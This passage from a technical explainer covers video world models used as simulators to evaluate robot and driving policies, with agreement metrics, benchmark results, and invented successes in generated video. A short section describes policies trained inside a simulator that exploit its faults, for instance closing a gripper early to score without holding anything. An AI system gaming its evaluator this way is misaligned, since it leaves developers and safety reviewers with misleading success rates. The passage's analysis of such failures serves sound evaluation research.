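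An engineer can also re-render the path from a failed run with another renderer, keeping the path fixed, as OmniDreams did to compare image quality. To find out whether the images caused the mistake, the engineer would let the policy drive again with the new images. AlpaSim's logs remain after a run, so a separate program can later score the run by a new criterion. At Waymo's scale, most of this work has to be automatic. Its AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, and engineers handle the most complex cases.

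The record omits anything that is missing from the state. OmniDreams's developers also trained a version that can animate an unusual object, such as an animal, after someone has edited it into the first frame. The animal has no box in AlpaSim's state, so a collision score computed from the boxes would miss a car driving through it. Snow added through the text prompt causes a similar problem, because the prompt changes the scene's appearance but not its physics. The car will brake as if the road were dry unless an engineer also reduces the grip in the vehicle model.

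### When camera and lidar disagree

OmniDreams generates only camera images, which is enough for the policies NVIDIA tested with it. Waymo's software combines cameras with lidar and radar, so its simulator has to produce data that agree across sensors. If the generated image shows a cyclist 12 metres ahead while the lidar points put him at 15, the software might register two cyclists or discard one of the measurements as noise. If it then brakes too late, the simulator caused the fault. *ZYT-World* (2026) argues that even with cameras alone, if the simulated cameras differ from the real car's in number, position or image statistics, the difference reaches the policy as a perception error.

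Waymo has not explained how its model keeps camera and lidar data consistent, but other researchers have published methods. *UniDriveDreamer* (2026) stores each lidar scan as an image whose pixels hold distances and compresses it with a separate autoencoder. One diffusion transformer then processes the lidar and camera latents together, so each can influence the other during denoising. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, describe systems that first build a single overhead map of the scene, then generate both outputs from it. *Sensor2Sensor* (2026), which converts recordings from one set of sensors to another, evaluates its lidar output with the Chamfer distance, which combines the average distance from each generated point to the nearest real one with the average distance from each real point to the nearest generated one.

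Agreement between the sensors doesn't prove that either is right, because a model can put the cyclist at the same wrong distance in both. In a hybrid simulator, an engineer could check each sensor's data against the recorded state. Too much agreement can also mislead, because real sensors sometimes contradict each other, as when laser pulses pass through windows or scatter in fog. Software developed only with data in which the sensors agree may handle those moments badly. Waymo's announcement does not mention radar, which its cars rely on when heavy rain, fog or dust blocks the cameras, so a full test of the software in a generated storm would need simulated radar too.

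## Testing robot policies inside generated video

Unlike robotaxi companies, developers of robot arms have to set up each real trial by hand. Someone puts the objects back in place, starts the policy, watches it and records whether it worked. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the OpenVLA project's figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials. Training produces many versions of a policy, and developers need to know which to keep. Several groups therefore test the versions in generated video and check whether the results agree with those from real trials or, in some studies, from a physics simulator.

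### From a first image to a verdict

The test starts with a real image of the scene, usually from several cameras. The policy receives the image and an instruction and outputs a short series of movements. The video world model then generates the frames that should follow. The policy receives the newest frame and chooses its next movements, and this repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model then watches the clip and decides whether the robot completed the task. Running many such rollouts from different first images gives the policy's simulated success rate.

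Many policies also need the robot's joint angles, which the frames don't supply. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates them by adding up the joint movements the policy has commanded. This works as long as the arm moves as commanded. If a real arm pressed against the edge of a table and stopped, the calculated angles would keep changing as if the arm had moved through it.

The first images also have to be new to the world model, or it might reproduce an ending from its training data. Ma and colleagues train on none of the test episodes, which include both successes and failures so that a model can't score well by always predicting success.

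### Four measures of agreement

Suppose there are n policies. Policy i has a success rate R_i in the reference trials and S_i in the generated video, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the policies. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of rates fit a straight line:

r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[ Σ (R_i − R̄)² · Σ (S_i − S̄)² ].

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and near 0 when there is no linear relation. The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks (first, second, third) instead of their rates, so it measures only whether the order agrees. The *mean absolute gap* is the average distance between the two rates:

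gap = (1/n) Σ |S_i − R_i|.

The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, takes into account how much a ranking mistake matters. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference in real success among them, and averages the results:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · [1 if S and R order i and j differently, otherwise 0].

For example, three policies might succeed in 20, 50 and 80 percent of real trials and in 45, 65 and 85 percent of simulated ones. Plotted against each other, the two sets of rates form a straight line, and the simulation ranks the policies correctly, so both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. But the simulated rates are too high by 25, 15 and 5 percentage points, an average of 15.

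If the simulator instead swapped the top two policies, giving 45, 85 and 65, the Spearman correlation would fall to 0.5 and the MMRV would rise to 0.2. If those two policies had real success rates of 78 and 80 percent, the same swap would still give a Spearman correlation of 0.5, but the MMRV would be only about 0.01, because choosing the wrong policy would lower the real success rate by just 2 percentage points.

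The first simulator is reliable enough for a developer who wants the best of the three policies, but not for a safety reviewer who requires 60 percent success. She would pass the middle policy, which succeeds 65 percent of the time in the simulator but only 50 percent in reality. She could correct the simulated rates if she knew their linear relationship to the real ones (here, the real rate is 1.5 times the simulated rate minus 47.5), but she would need real trials to find it, and it might not hold for a fourth policy. A success rate also doesn't show how a policy fails, so an arm that stops short of the cup counts the same as one that hits someone's hand.

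### The Gemini Robotics tests

The Google DeepMind study introduced earlier, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared its simulated results with more than 1,600 trials on a real robot, ALOHA 2, which has two arms and works at a table. The eight policies were versions of a vision-language-action model, which maps images and an instruction directly to actions, in this case one second of movement at a time. The adapted Veo 2 takes the planned arm poses as input and generates four camera views together, one from above, one from the side and one from each wrist, because a single view often misses part of the scene.

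The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. The researchers made 80 combinations of scene and instruction by moving objects, adding others, changing the backdrop and rewording the instructions. Some instructions had typing errors, and some were in Spanish. Each simulated rollout began with the first images of a matching real trial.

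The simulator ranked the policies well but underestimated their success rates. Some of the extra failures may come from the generator's trouble with small objects in contact with the gripper. The real rates are uncertain too. With 80 trials and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points, so the real trials also couldn't reliably separate two policies only a few points apart.

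The researchers then tested scenes unlike the training data. An image-editing model changed the overhead picture, and another version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views to match. The edits introduced a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. To check the predictions, the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies in them.

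For the policy that did best in the ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt its performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Results from the real trials largely matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only four conditions, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 or more about 7 percent of the time.

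The researchers also compared the five policies with one another under each change. The predictions matched reality best for the cloth and the toys. When the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, every policy did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict.

In the third part of the study, the researchers looked for unsafe behaviour. They used a language model to help select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the danger was clear only from the image and the words together. They left out requests that are dangerous from the wording alone, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can refuse those without running the policy. In one scene, a pair of scissors lay on an open laptop. When told to close the laptop, the policy closed it on the scissors, which could have broken the screen. It did the same with real props, as it had in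 the red-block scene described earlier.

These repeats show that generated video can lead testers to real faults before anyone gets hurt, but they don't show what share of unsafe behaviours the simulator finds. To estimate that, the researchers would also have to rebuild scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely and count how often the real one behaved unsafely, and the study reports no such count.

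Its rollouts also last only eight seconds, and the researchers say that generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more is an unsolved problem. An eight-second test might miss later failures, such as an arm putting a cup down safely and then knocking it over while reaching for the next one.

### WorldGym and RoboWorld

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also compares its results with those from real robots. Its simulator needs only one starting frame, and a vision-language model judges the rollouts. The paper reports that simulated success rates correlate highly with real ones, and that policies rank in the same order in both settings across versions, sizes and stages of training. The simulated tests also showed that current policies have trouble telling objects apart by shape. Quevedo and colleagues say their model follows the robot's own motion faithfully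 but that realistic interaction with objects is still hard. This could skew the results, since most of these tasks depend on what happens after the gripper touches something.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) also find a strong correlation between results in the simulator and results on real robots, across several tasks and training stages. Their model can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, so the method is not limited to short rollouts like those in the Veo study.

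Jeon and colleagues compared RoboWorld's scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on trials with real robots in many places. They ran eight of the leaderboard's policies in simulation from the starting images of RoboArena trials, producing 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each. Generating these 35 or so hours of robot time took 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre AI chip. The simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a Spearman correlation of 0.970, which is roughly what results when two neighbours in a ranking of eight swap ranks.

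Part of this agreement comes from the scoring. The judge awards 0 to 5 points for progress on the task, including partial credit if the generator fails partway, for example by making an object disappear. Counting only complete successes lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.922 and the Pearson correlation to 0.901. Partial credit makes sense for ranking, because a policy shouldn't rank lower due to the simulator's mistake. But a reviewer who needs to know how often a real robot would fail can't get that from an average of 3 points out of 5. The lower correlations are the relevant ones for that reviewer, though they still don't measure the size of the gap between simulated and real results.

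Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like places where large-scale robot trials are impractical, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the researchers suggest that the simulator could support reliable testing before robots go to such places. The comparison can't establish this, because the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms. If darkness and dust in a real mine hurt some policies more than others, an accurate simulator would produce a different ranking from the leaderboard's. The high correlation shows that editing the images hardly affected the ranking, which could mean that the policies are robust or that the simulator leaves out what makes mines difficult.

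### PrimeSim, measured against another simulator

The closest numerical agreement comes from Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *PrimeSim*, but they compared it with LIBERO, a physics simulator. They ran eight versions of one policy from the same 300 starting states in both simulators. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 percent. PrimeSim ranked all eight versions in the same order as LIBERO, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00. The mean absolute difference between the two simulators' success rates was 2.8 percentage points, and the largest was 7.0.

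For comparison, the researchers tested another video model, Wan2.2-FT. It had a Pearson correlation of 0.91, but it underrated the three best policies by 12.0 to 18.3 percentage points. Those policies succeeded 79.0, 82.0 and 85.0 percent of the time in LIBERO, but 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 percent of the time in Wan2.2-FT, which put the best of the three last. A developer using the simulated rates to choose among them would have been misled, despite the high correlation. Such a correlation is easy to get over a wide range of policies, because even a crude simulator can distinguish a policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time from one that succeeds 85 percent of the time.

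LIBERO allows a cleaner comparison than a physical setup would, because it can restore a starting state exactly. It also tracks the position of every object, so there is no doubt about whether a task succeeded. But its images and contact physics are simplified, and a video model that reproduced LIBERO perfectly would reproduce those simplifications too. A gap of 2.8 points from LIBERO could be much larger on a real robot. Davies and colleagues say they have not yet shown that PrimeSim can play the same role for physical hardware.

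### Single rollouts

A safety reviewer often needs to know whether a single generated clip shows what the robot would really do. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldLine* with 100 recorded trajectories, half successes and half failures. Fifty came from RoboTwin, a physics simulator, and fifty from AgiBot, a collection of robot recordings. Their model generated a video from each trajectory's first images and recorded actions. A vision-language model then described what happened in the video, and fixed rules turned the description into a verdict.

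WorldLine's verdicts matched the recorded outcomes 74 percent of the time, averaged over five draws of the noise, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other models scored between 71 and 73 percent, but differences this small mean little with only 100 trajectories. The actions were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover a problem that arises in a closed loop, where a wrong frame can change what the policy does next.

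A simulator can be right about only 74 percent of individual rollouts and still produce success rates that correlate above 0.9 with real ones. Suppose it gets 26 percent of successes and 26 percent of failures wrong. Policies that really succeed in 20, 50 and 80 percent of trials would then have simulated success rates of about 36, 50 and 64 percent. The order is right and the correlation is exactly 1. Averaging over many rollouts therefore preserves the ranking of the policies, but a reviewer with a single clip still has a 26 percent chance of seeing the wrong outcome.

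Even a perfect simulator couldn't always match a single real trial in a closed loop, because the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start. If a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, two real trials have the same outcome 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A low match rate can therefore come from chance in the real trials as well as from errors in the model. The tester can separate the two by repeating the real trial.

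Ma and colleagues built the WMBench benchmark to test which video models get such outcomes right. It contains 2,989 trajectories from real robots on eight tasks. They took 324,000 short generated segments from more than 100 teams' entries to a public challenge and joined them into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Human annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3. An episode could score 2 or 3 only if its outcome matched that of the real trial, and visual quality decided between the two.

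Some common measures of video quality were misleading for choosing a simulator. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the annotators' scores, because a model can score well on it by generating a still picture and ignoring the robot's actions. Models that made good short clips also often drifted badly over 40 seconds, so a tester who picks a simulator because a few seconds of its video look good may pick one that produces wrong results.

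Zheng and colleagues also used WorldLine's predictions for planning, again with RoboTwin as the reference. A policy proposed 32 action sequences, WorldLine generated a video of each, a judge picked the best-looking outcome, and the robot in RoboTwin carried out that sequence. This raised the success rate of one policy, π0.5, by 19.1 percentage points to 78.0 percent. When the judge saw RoboTwin's own footage of the 32 attempts instead of generated video, π0.5 reached 89.3 percent, so errors in the generated video probably account for much of the 11-point gap.

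### Policies the simulator has not met

All these correlations were measured on the policies in the study. A new policy may move faster, grip objects differently or reach parts of the table the others never reached, and the simulator may be much less accurate in those cases.

A standard result in the theory of learned simulators makes this more precise. Let ε be the model's error at one step, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event in the next frame. If the same judge scores both kinds of footage, then for a policy π

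|S(π) − R(π)| ≤ Σ_t E_π[ε_t],

where E_π is the average over the situations that π gets into in the real world. The policy appears on both sides of the inequality. A simulator has no single error that a tester could measure once and apply to every policy.

Suppose a rollout has 80 steps, and the error is 0.001 per step for the slow, careful movements in the training footage. The simulated success rate can be off by at most 8 percentage points. If a new policy slides cups across the table instead of lifting them, and the error rises to 0.05 on ten of the 80 steps, the limit rises to 57 points. The actual gap might be far smaller, but the results from earlier policies no longer rule out a large one.

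WorldLine provides some evidence that a simulator's usefulness depends on the policy it is used with. Its training data included about 200 hours of failed attempts. With a version trained only on successes, the gain from planning fell only from 19.1 to 18.3 points for the policy π0.5, but from 21.4 to 10.6 for a second policy, LingBot-VLA. A developer who tested the weaker simulator only with π0.5 would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

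A simulator is more likely to overestimate a policy's success rate when developers use its score to choose or train that policy. If 20 versions of a policy each succeed 60 percent of the time, and the simulator's estimates are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 69 percent on average. A developer who keeps the version with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its success rate by about 9 points, because she selected it for its high score.

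Training inside the simulator repeats this selection thousands of times, and it can favour actions that succeed only because of a fault in the model. For instance, the generator might tend to show a firm grip whenever the robot's fingers close near a cup. A policy that learns to close its fingers slightly too early would then score well without holding anything. Invented task completions of this kind are a known fault. In the extreme case, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller scored almost perfectly in the simulated game but worse than random play in the real one.

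Davies and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence on this, and it is encouraging but limited. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside PrimeSim for 200 steps. The improvement carried over to LIBERO, where the policy's success rate rose from 61.7 to 73.2 percent, while PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 percent. But they deliberately kept the training short, and longer training would give the policy more opportunity to exploit PrimeSim's faults. The reference was also again a simulator.

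A tester can check whether the simulator exaggerates the new policy's success rate by running the policy on the real robot, in scenes that match some of the simulated rollouts' starting images. Fifty real trials give a success rate with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a large exaggeration but not a small one. The tester should pick the starting images at random, not only where the generated clip looks worrying, because the simulator's false successes will be among the clips that look fine.

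## Generated physics that is wrong and actions that are ignored

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup, but its gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the handle. On a real table, the cup stays where it is. A video world model given the same commands may generate *impossible motion*, in which the cup vanishes, merges with its saucer or speeds up with nothing touching it. It may *ignore the action* and show a smooth reach that ends in a different place from the one commanded. Or it may show a *false success*, in which the gripper lifts a cup it should have missed.

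Anyone watching can notice a cup vanishing, because real cups don't vanish. An ignored action is harder to notice, because the viewer needs to know what the commands were and where they should have moved the robot's arm, and logs usually store commands as columns of numbers. An invented success is even harder to notice, because the clip resembles thousands of real recordings and ends the way everyone hoped. Measures of visual quality don't catch it either. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiraBench*, a benchmark for robot world models, that a model that shows success by default can score as well on these measures as one that follows the commands.

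### What models learn from moving balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of such errors in simulated scenes simple enough to measure. They used a physics program to generate two-dimensional videos of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided, or fell in a curve. They then trained video diffusion models to continue each clip from its first three frames, which are enough to determine a ball's speed, and compared the ball's speed in the generated frames with its true speed.

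The models were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. In the rolling task, a model trained on three million clips had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method alone produces on flawless videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but not outside it.

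The mistakes outside the training range suggest that the models had copied the most similar training clip instead of learning a law of motion. In one experiment, the training data contained only fast balls rolling left or right. When a model was given the first frames of a slow ball and had to continue the clip, the ball sometimes reversed direction. In another, the training data contained red balls and blue squares, and when a model had to continue a clip of a red square, the square turned into a ball. The models matched colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last. A robot simulator that copied clips in the same way, trained on white paper cups and blue mugs, might show a white mug crumpling in the gripper.

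New combinations of familiar objects were easier. The researchers made scenes with four objects chosen from a set of eight, trained on 60 of the 70 possible combinations and tested on the other ten. As the training set grew from 600,000 clips to six million, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67 to 10 percent.

These models had at most a few hundred million parameters. Current generators have far more, so the numbers don't apply to them. The distinction between new combinations and cases outside the training range is still useful. A familiar cup on a familiar tray is a new combination if the training footage never shows them together, whereas an arm that moves twice as fast as any in the footage is outside the range.

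### Realistic video and correct physics

Kang and colleagues used simple shapes because real scenes are hard to measure. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that uses film of real scenes. The researchers staged 66 events, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck standing in the middle, and filmed each one twice from three angles. A model received the beginning of a clip and generated the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much things move. Two real takes of the same event never match exactly, so the researchers set the agreement between them as 100 percent.

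The best model scored 29.5 percent on the benchmark, and the scores had no relation to how realistic the videos looked. Some models, including Sora, received only a single image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so part of their error was unavoidable. The 29.5 percent is now out of date because the test covered models available in January 2025, but the benchmark's motion measures are still used on newer models.

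### Changing one thing in the scene

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) applied these measures to nine open models that generate video from an image and a text, including Wan2.2 and Cosmos3-Nano. Its benchmark, CausalCascade, contains 50 computer-animated scenes in which one event sets off the next, as in a row of falling dominoes. A physics simulation supplies the correct video.

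The main score is the area where both videos show motion divided by the area where at least one does. For example, two equal squares that half overlap score one third. The nine models averaged 0.194 when only the location of the motion counted, and 0.043 when the timing also had to match. The models roughly predicted where something would happen but not how it would unfold.

Giving the models a text description of the whole chain of events raised the average score for matching place and time only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.067. When the researchers stretched and shifted the timing of the generated videos to fit the correct ones as well as possible, the score reached 0.104, so poor timing explains some of the remaining gap but not most of it.

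The researchers then tested the effect of changing one thing in a scene. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and ran the physics again. This gave them 225 pairs of correct videos, one with the change and one without, and each model generated a matching pair for each.

Suppose the change removes the fifth of ten dominoes. In the correct videos, the first four fall either way, but the last five fall only if the fifth is there. The *effect* score measures whether motion appears or disappears in the generated pair where it does in the correct pair, so the last five dominoes should stay standing when the fifth is removed. The *preservation* score measures whether motion shared by both correct videos also appears in both generated videos, so the first four should still fall. A model that generates the same motion with or without the fifth domino gets a poor effect score,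 and one that generates a completely different scene gets a poor preservation score.

All nine models had low effect scores for all four kinds of change. Some generated nearly identical videos when the change should have mattered, and others generated videos that differed in the wrong ways. The highest preservation scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some of these low scores may be due to chance, because a generator can produce different futures from the same image, and a small difference early in a chain of collisions can grow. Comparing two videos generated from identical inputs would show how much variation is due to chance.

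The low preservation scores are a problem for the earlier test, which edited the laptop out of the starting image. If the generator also changes other things, the policy may take a new path because of those changes rather than the laptop's removal.

Li, Xu and colleagues also examined 90 generated videos to find where each first went wrong. In 84.4 percent, the first error was basic: an object changed or vanished, or an expected event never happened. The videos therefore often failed before the models got to the harder part of the chain. But these models generate video from text, not motor commands, so the benchmark can't measure how well a robot simulator follows its inputs.

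### Whether the arm follows its commands

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called WorldEcho. The physics simulator RoboTwin executed 1,750 action sequences and recorded the correct result of each, including failures. World models then generated videos from the same starting images and actions.

Some of the actions came from expert demonstrations, which make up most robot training data. The others were expert actions replayed from a different starting state, expert actions with small changes, actions chosen by a learned policy, and actions drawn from the whole range the arm can perform. A separate network estimated the gripper's path from each video, with an average error of 3.3 millimetres on the reference videos. The researchers compared the generated and correct paths, and gave a fixed penalty to any video in which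 the image broke down or the arm became blurred or disappeared.

Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all had larger errors on the other kinds of action than on expert actions, by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres. Without the penalty for broken video, the error in the paths was still 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres larger, which can be enough to miss a cup's handle. The share of broken videos also rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. A developer who tested these models only on expert actions would have underestimated both problems, which matters because a new policy is likely to make the kinds of movement that experts don't.

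Training on a broader range of actions reduced the error in all six models. The researchers' model, WorldSync, which also used the broader data, had the lowest overall error. They then used it to train policies for four tasks on real robots. These policies had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than policies trained in Ctrl-World, a world model trained only on expert demonstrations. The size of each gain is uncertain because each result came from 25 trials, and the two simulators differed in design as well as data. On the pen-collecting task, training in Ctrl-World lowered the success rate from 72 to 64 percent, a difference of only two trials.

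WorldEcho can miss errors in timing and in how objects move. Before comparing two paths, it stretches them in time to find the best match, so an arm that arrives half a second late can still score well, even if a rolling cup would have passed it by then. It also tracks the gripper but not the object, so a video in which the arm follows the commands exactly can score well even if a cup rises with the gripper without being touched.

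### Successes that the simulator invents

MiraBench tests for this kind of error. Yang and colleagues kept the first image the same but altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too soon or letting it overshoot the object. The *failure preservation* score is the percentage of altered actions for which the generated video also shows a failure. A vision-language model judged whether each video showed a failure, using frames near the end.

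The robot models that take numerical commands preserved between 12.8 and 48.7 percent of the failures. The lowest figure came from a 14-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's DreamDojo, which completed 92 percent of the ordinary tasks. Someone who tested only whether correct actions succeed would find it a convincing simulator.

Wan2.1, a general video generator that takes text, scored highest at 87.2 percent. Comparing it with the robot models is not quite fair, because the text models received a written description of the failure, while the robot models had to infer it from a change in their numerical input.

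Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is training data in which nearly every attempt succeeds. Under their hypothesis, a prediction is the product of how often such scenes end in a given way and how well that ending fits the action. If 99 of 100 training clips of cups end with a successful lift, and the altered command fits a failure 20 times better than a success, the odds of a success are 99 to 20. The model would then show a successful lift 83 percent of the time.

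*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much invented successes distort policy evaluation. Four policies attempted three RoboTwin tasks a total of 240 times and succeeded 96 times. Ctrl-World and the researchers' own model, DreamTrue, each generated a video of every attempt from its recorded actions, and people judged the videos without knowing which model had made them.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
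|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in predicted success rates (percentage points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |

DreamTrue did better mainly because it turned fewer failures into successes. Its average prediction was only 0.42 points too high, partly because 12 false successes nearly cancelled out 11 missed successes. A safety reviewer cares more that DreamTrue still turned one failure in twelve into a success. That share could be higher on a real robot, because the reference was also a simulator and DreamTrue had trained on other recordings from it.

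A laboratory can run a similar check with failures it has already recorded. It takes the commands from, say, 100 failed attempts, replays them in the world model, and counts how many succeed on screen. Even if none do, the true rate of false successes on such failures could be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Training a model on what actions change

Ordinary training gives a model one recorded future for each starting image, so it never learns what would have happened if the arm had moved differently. *Counterfactual training* adds such alternatives. In a simulator this is simple, because an engineer can restore the same starting state and run two different actions from it. Chen and colleagues use such pairs to train WorldSync. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, both runs start from the same noise ε at k = 0, and the model should minimize

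‖ [v_θ(ε, 0, c_A) − v_θ(ε, 0, c_B)] − (z_A − z_B) ‖²,

where c_A and c_B contain the same starting image but different actions, and z_A and z_B are the latents of the two correct videos. The correct velocities are z_A − ε and z_B − ε, so the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference the action made. In a test on ten tasks, adding this term reduced the error in the gripper's path by about 14 percent.

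Nobody can put every object back exactly where it was to film a real robot trying a different action from the same starting point. DreamTrue therefore trains on altered actions without real videos of them. It takes a recorded movement, shifts the gripper's final position, and calculates the joint movements that lead there. The video model then generates several videos of the altered movement. A vision-language model, trained on human annotations of faulty videos, estimates how likely each one is to contain a defect, such as a cup that rises after a missed grasp. Reinforcement learning uses these estimates to train the video model to produce fewer defects.

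Three people judged each video in a test of 160 altered movements. With the additional training, the share of videos with defects in how the robot and objects interact fell from 48.12 to 6.25 percent. This is better evidence that the training works than the comparison with Ctrl-World, because it compares the same model before and after. Another model, GE-Sim 2.0, had defects in 7.5 percent of videos, only two more of the 160.

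Before this additional training, DreamTrue followed the altered actions better than any other model in the comparison, but almost half of its videos still had interaction defects. A model can move the arm correctly without making the objects respond correctly.

The defect detector receives the generated video but not the commands, so it can miss some invented successes. If the model draws the gripper where the commands put it but invents a successful grasp, the cup floats beside the fingers, and the detector can recognize the defect. But if the commanded grip was too weak, it looks the same on video as a firm one, so there is no visible defect to detect. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the camera's view is blocked, the detector may also reward videos that look right but are physically wrong.

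*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) introduces another method, action-effect matching, which needs neither pairs of runs nor a detector. While a real robot moves objects around, a program adds and records small random changes to its commands. The training then checks whether the generated videos respond to these changes as the real videos did.

For example, suppose the program lengthens or shortens a push by one centimetre at random, and the real cup travels 11 or 9 centimetres as a result. Multiply each change by the distance and take the average: (1 × 11 + (−1) × 9) / 2 = 1. If the generated cup always travels 10 centimetres, the average is 0, which reveals that the model ignores the change. If it travels 9 centimetres after a longer push and 11 after a shorter one, the average is −1. In all three cases, the cup travels 10 centimetres on average, so a test that only compared typical distances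 would miss both errors. The training penalizes the squared difference between the real and generated averages,

( E[g · φ(real video)] − E[g · φ(generated video)] )²,

where g is the random change minus its expected value, and φ is a simple measurement of the video. The full method adds up many such terms, one for each pair of measurements.

The researchers applied this training to two world models, DreamDojo and Cosmos3, on three robot setups, two of them real. The correlation between success rates in generated video and in the actual setup improved in all six cases. It rose from 0.468 to 0.790 for DreamDojo on DROID, a real single-arm setup, and from 0.298 to 0.694 for Cosmos3 on ALOHA-2, the two-armed robot from the Veo tests. Each correlation comes from only four policy versions and two tasks, so the individual values are uncertain, but an improvement in every case would be unlikely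 by chance.

A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers shuffled the random changes so that they no longer matched their videos, the training made Cosmos3's video worse instead of better. Better predictions also led to better choices in a simulated setup, where a planner that used DreamDojo to choose among candidate actions succeeded 60.0 percent of the time before the additional training and 68.3 percent after it.

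### What scale and robot data have fixed

Some of these errors have shrunk as models have grown and companies have collected more robot data, and others may too. Yang and colleagues used MiraBench to test DreamDojo in two sizes, each with and without further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot. Higher scores are better in every column.

| DreamDojo version | Objects stay consistent | Motion obeys simple physics | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures preserved |
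|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 21.3 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 38.7 | 7.8 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| 2 billion, more robot data | 43.3 | 25.5 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| 14 billion, more robot data | 53.0 | 22.7 | 92.0 | 12.8 |

Objects were more consistent in larger models and in models trained on robot data. Robot data also greatly improved the completion of ordinary tasks. Scores for simple physics, such as whether a falling object accelerates evenly, improved with robot data but hardly changed with model size. Even commercial video generators scored low on simple physics. Kling 3.0 Omni scored 14.6, compared with 85.7 for consistent objects.

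The larger model preserved failures less often than the smaller one. The smaller model also preserved them less often when it had more robot data, since all of those demonstrations were successful. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 39 test cases per model, so the drop from 48.7% to 12.8% is about 14 cases, which is hard to explain by chance, while the drop from 23.1% to 12.8% is only four.

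The scores also need careful reading because the failure test compares each altered video with the model's video of the unaltered action. If a model ignores the change, the test may count an invented success even if the task was never completed. The smallest model completed only 14 percent of ordinary tasks, yet the judge counted more than half of its altered actions as successes.

More data of the usual kind also doesn't stop objects from dissolving during long rollouts, according to *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a bowl turns into a shapeless blob within seconds. Ordinary training never includes the model's own flawed frames, so the researchers trained Ctrl-World on its own rollouts and rewarded the continuations closest to the real video. This reduced a standard measure of visible difference from the real video by 14 percent for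 the external cameras, and people preferred the new rollouts 80 percent of the time. Because the reward depends on a recorded future, the method directly teaches the model only about actions that a robot has already performed.

So the kind of data matters more than the amount. Training on a broader range of actions made all six WorldEcho models follow commands better, and training on altered actions removed most of DreamTrue's interaction defects without new robot recordings. Adding more demonstrations of success can make a simulator look better on ordinary tasks but show fewer of the failures that a safety test is meant to find. Driving simulators have a similar problem with collisions, which their training footage rarely contains.

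## Why rare hazards are missing from sampled futures

Suppose a reviewer watches 300 generated clips of a car driving through a town and sees no accidents. The generator may produce accidents at the real rate, which is too low to expect one in 300 clips. Or it may produce them less often than they really happen. Generating more clips makes up for a small sample, but it doesn't correct a generator that is biased towards safe endings.

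### How many clips a correct model needs

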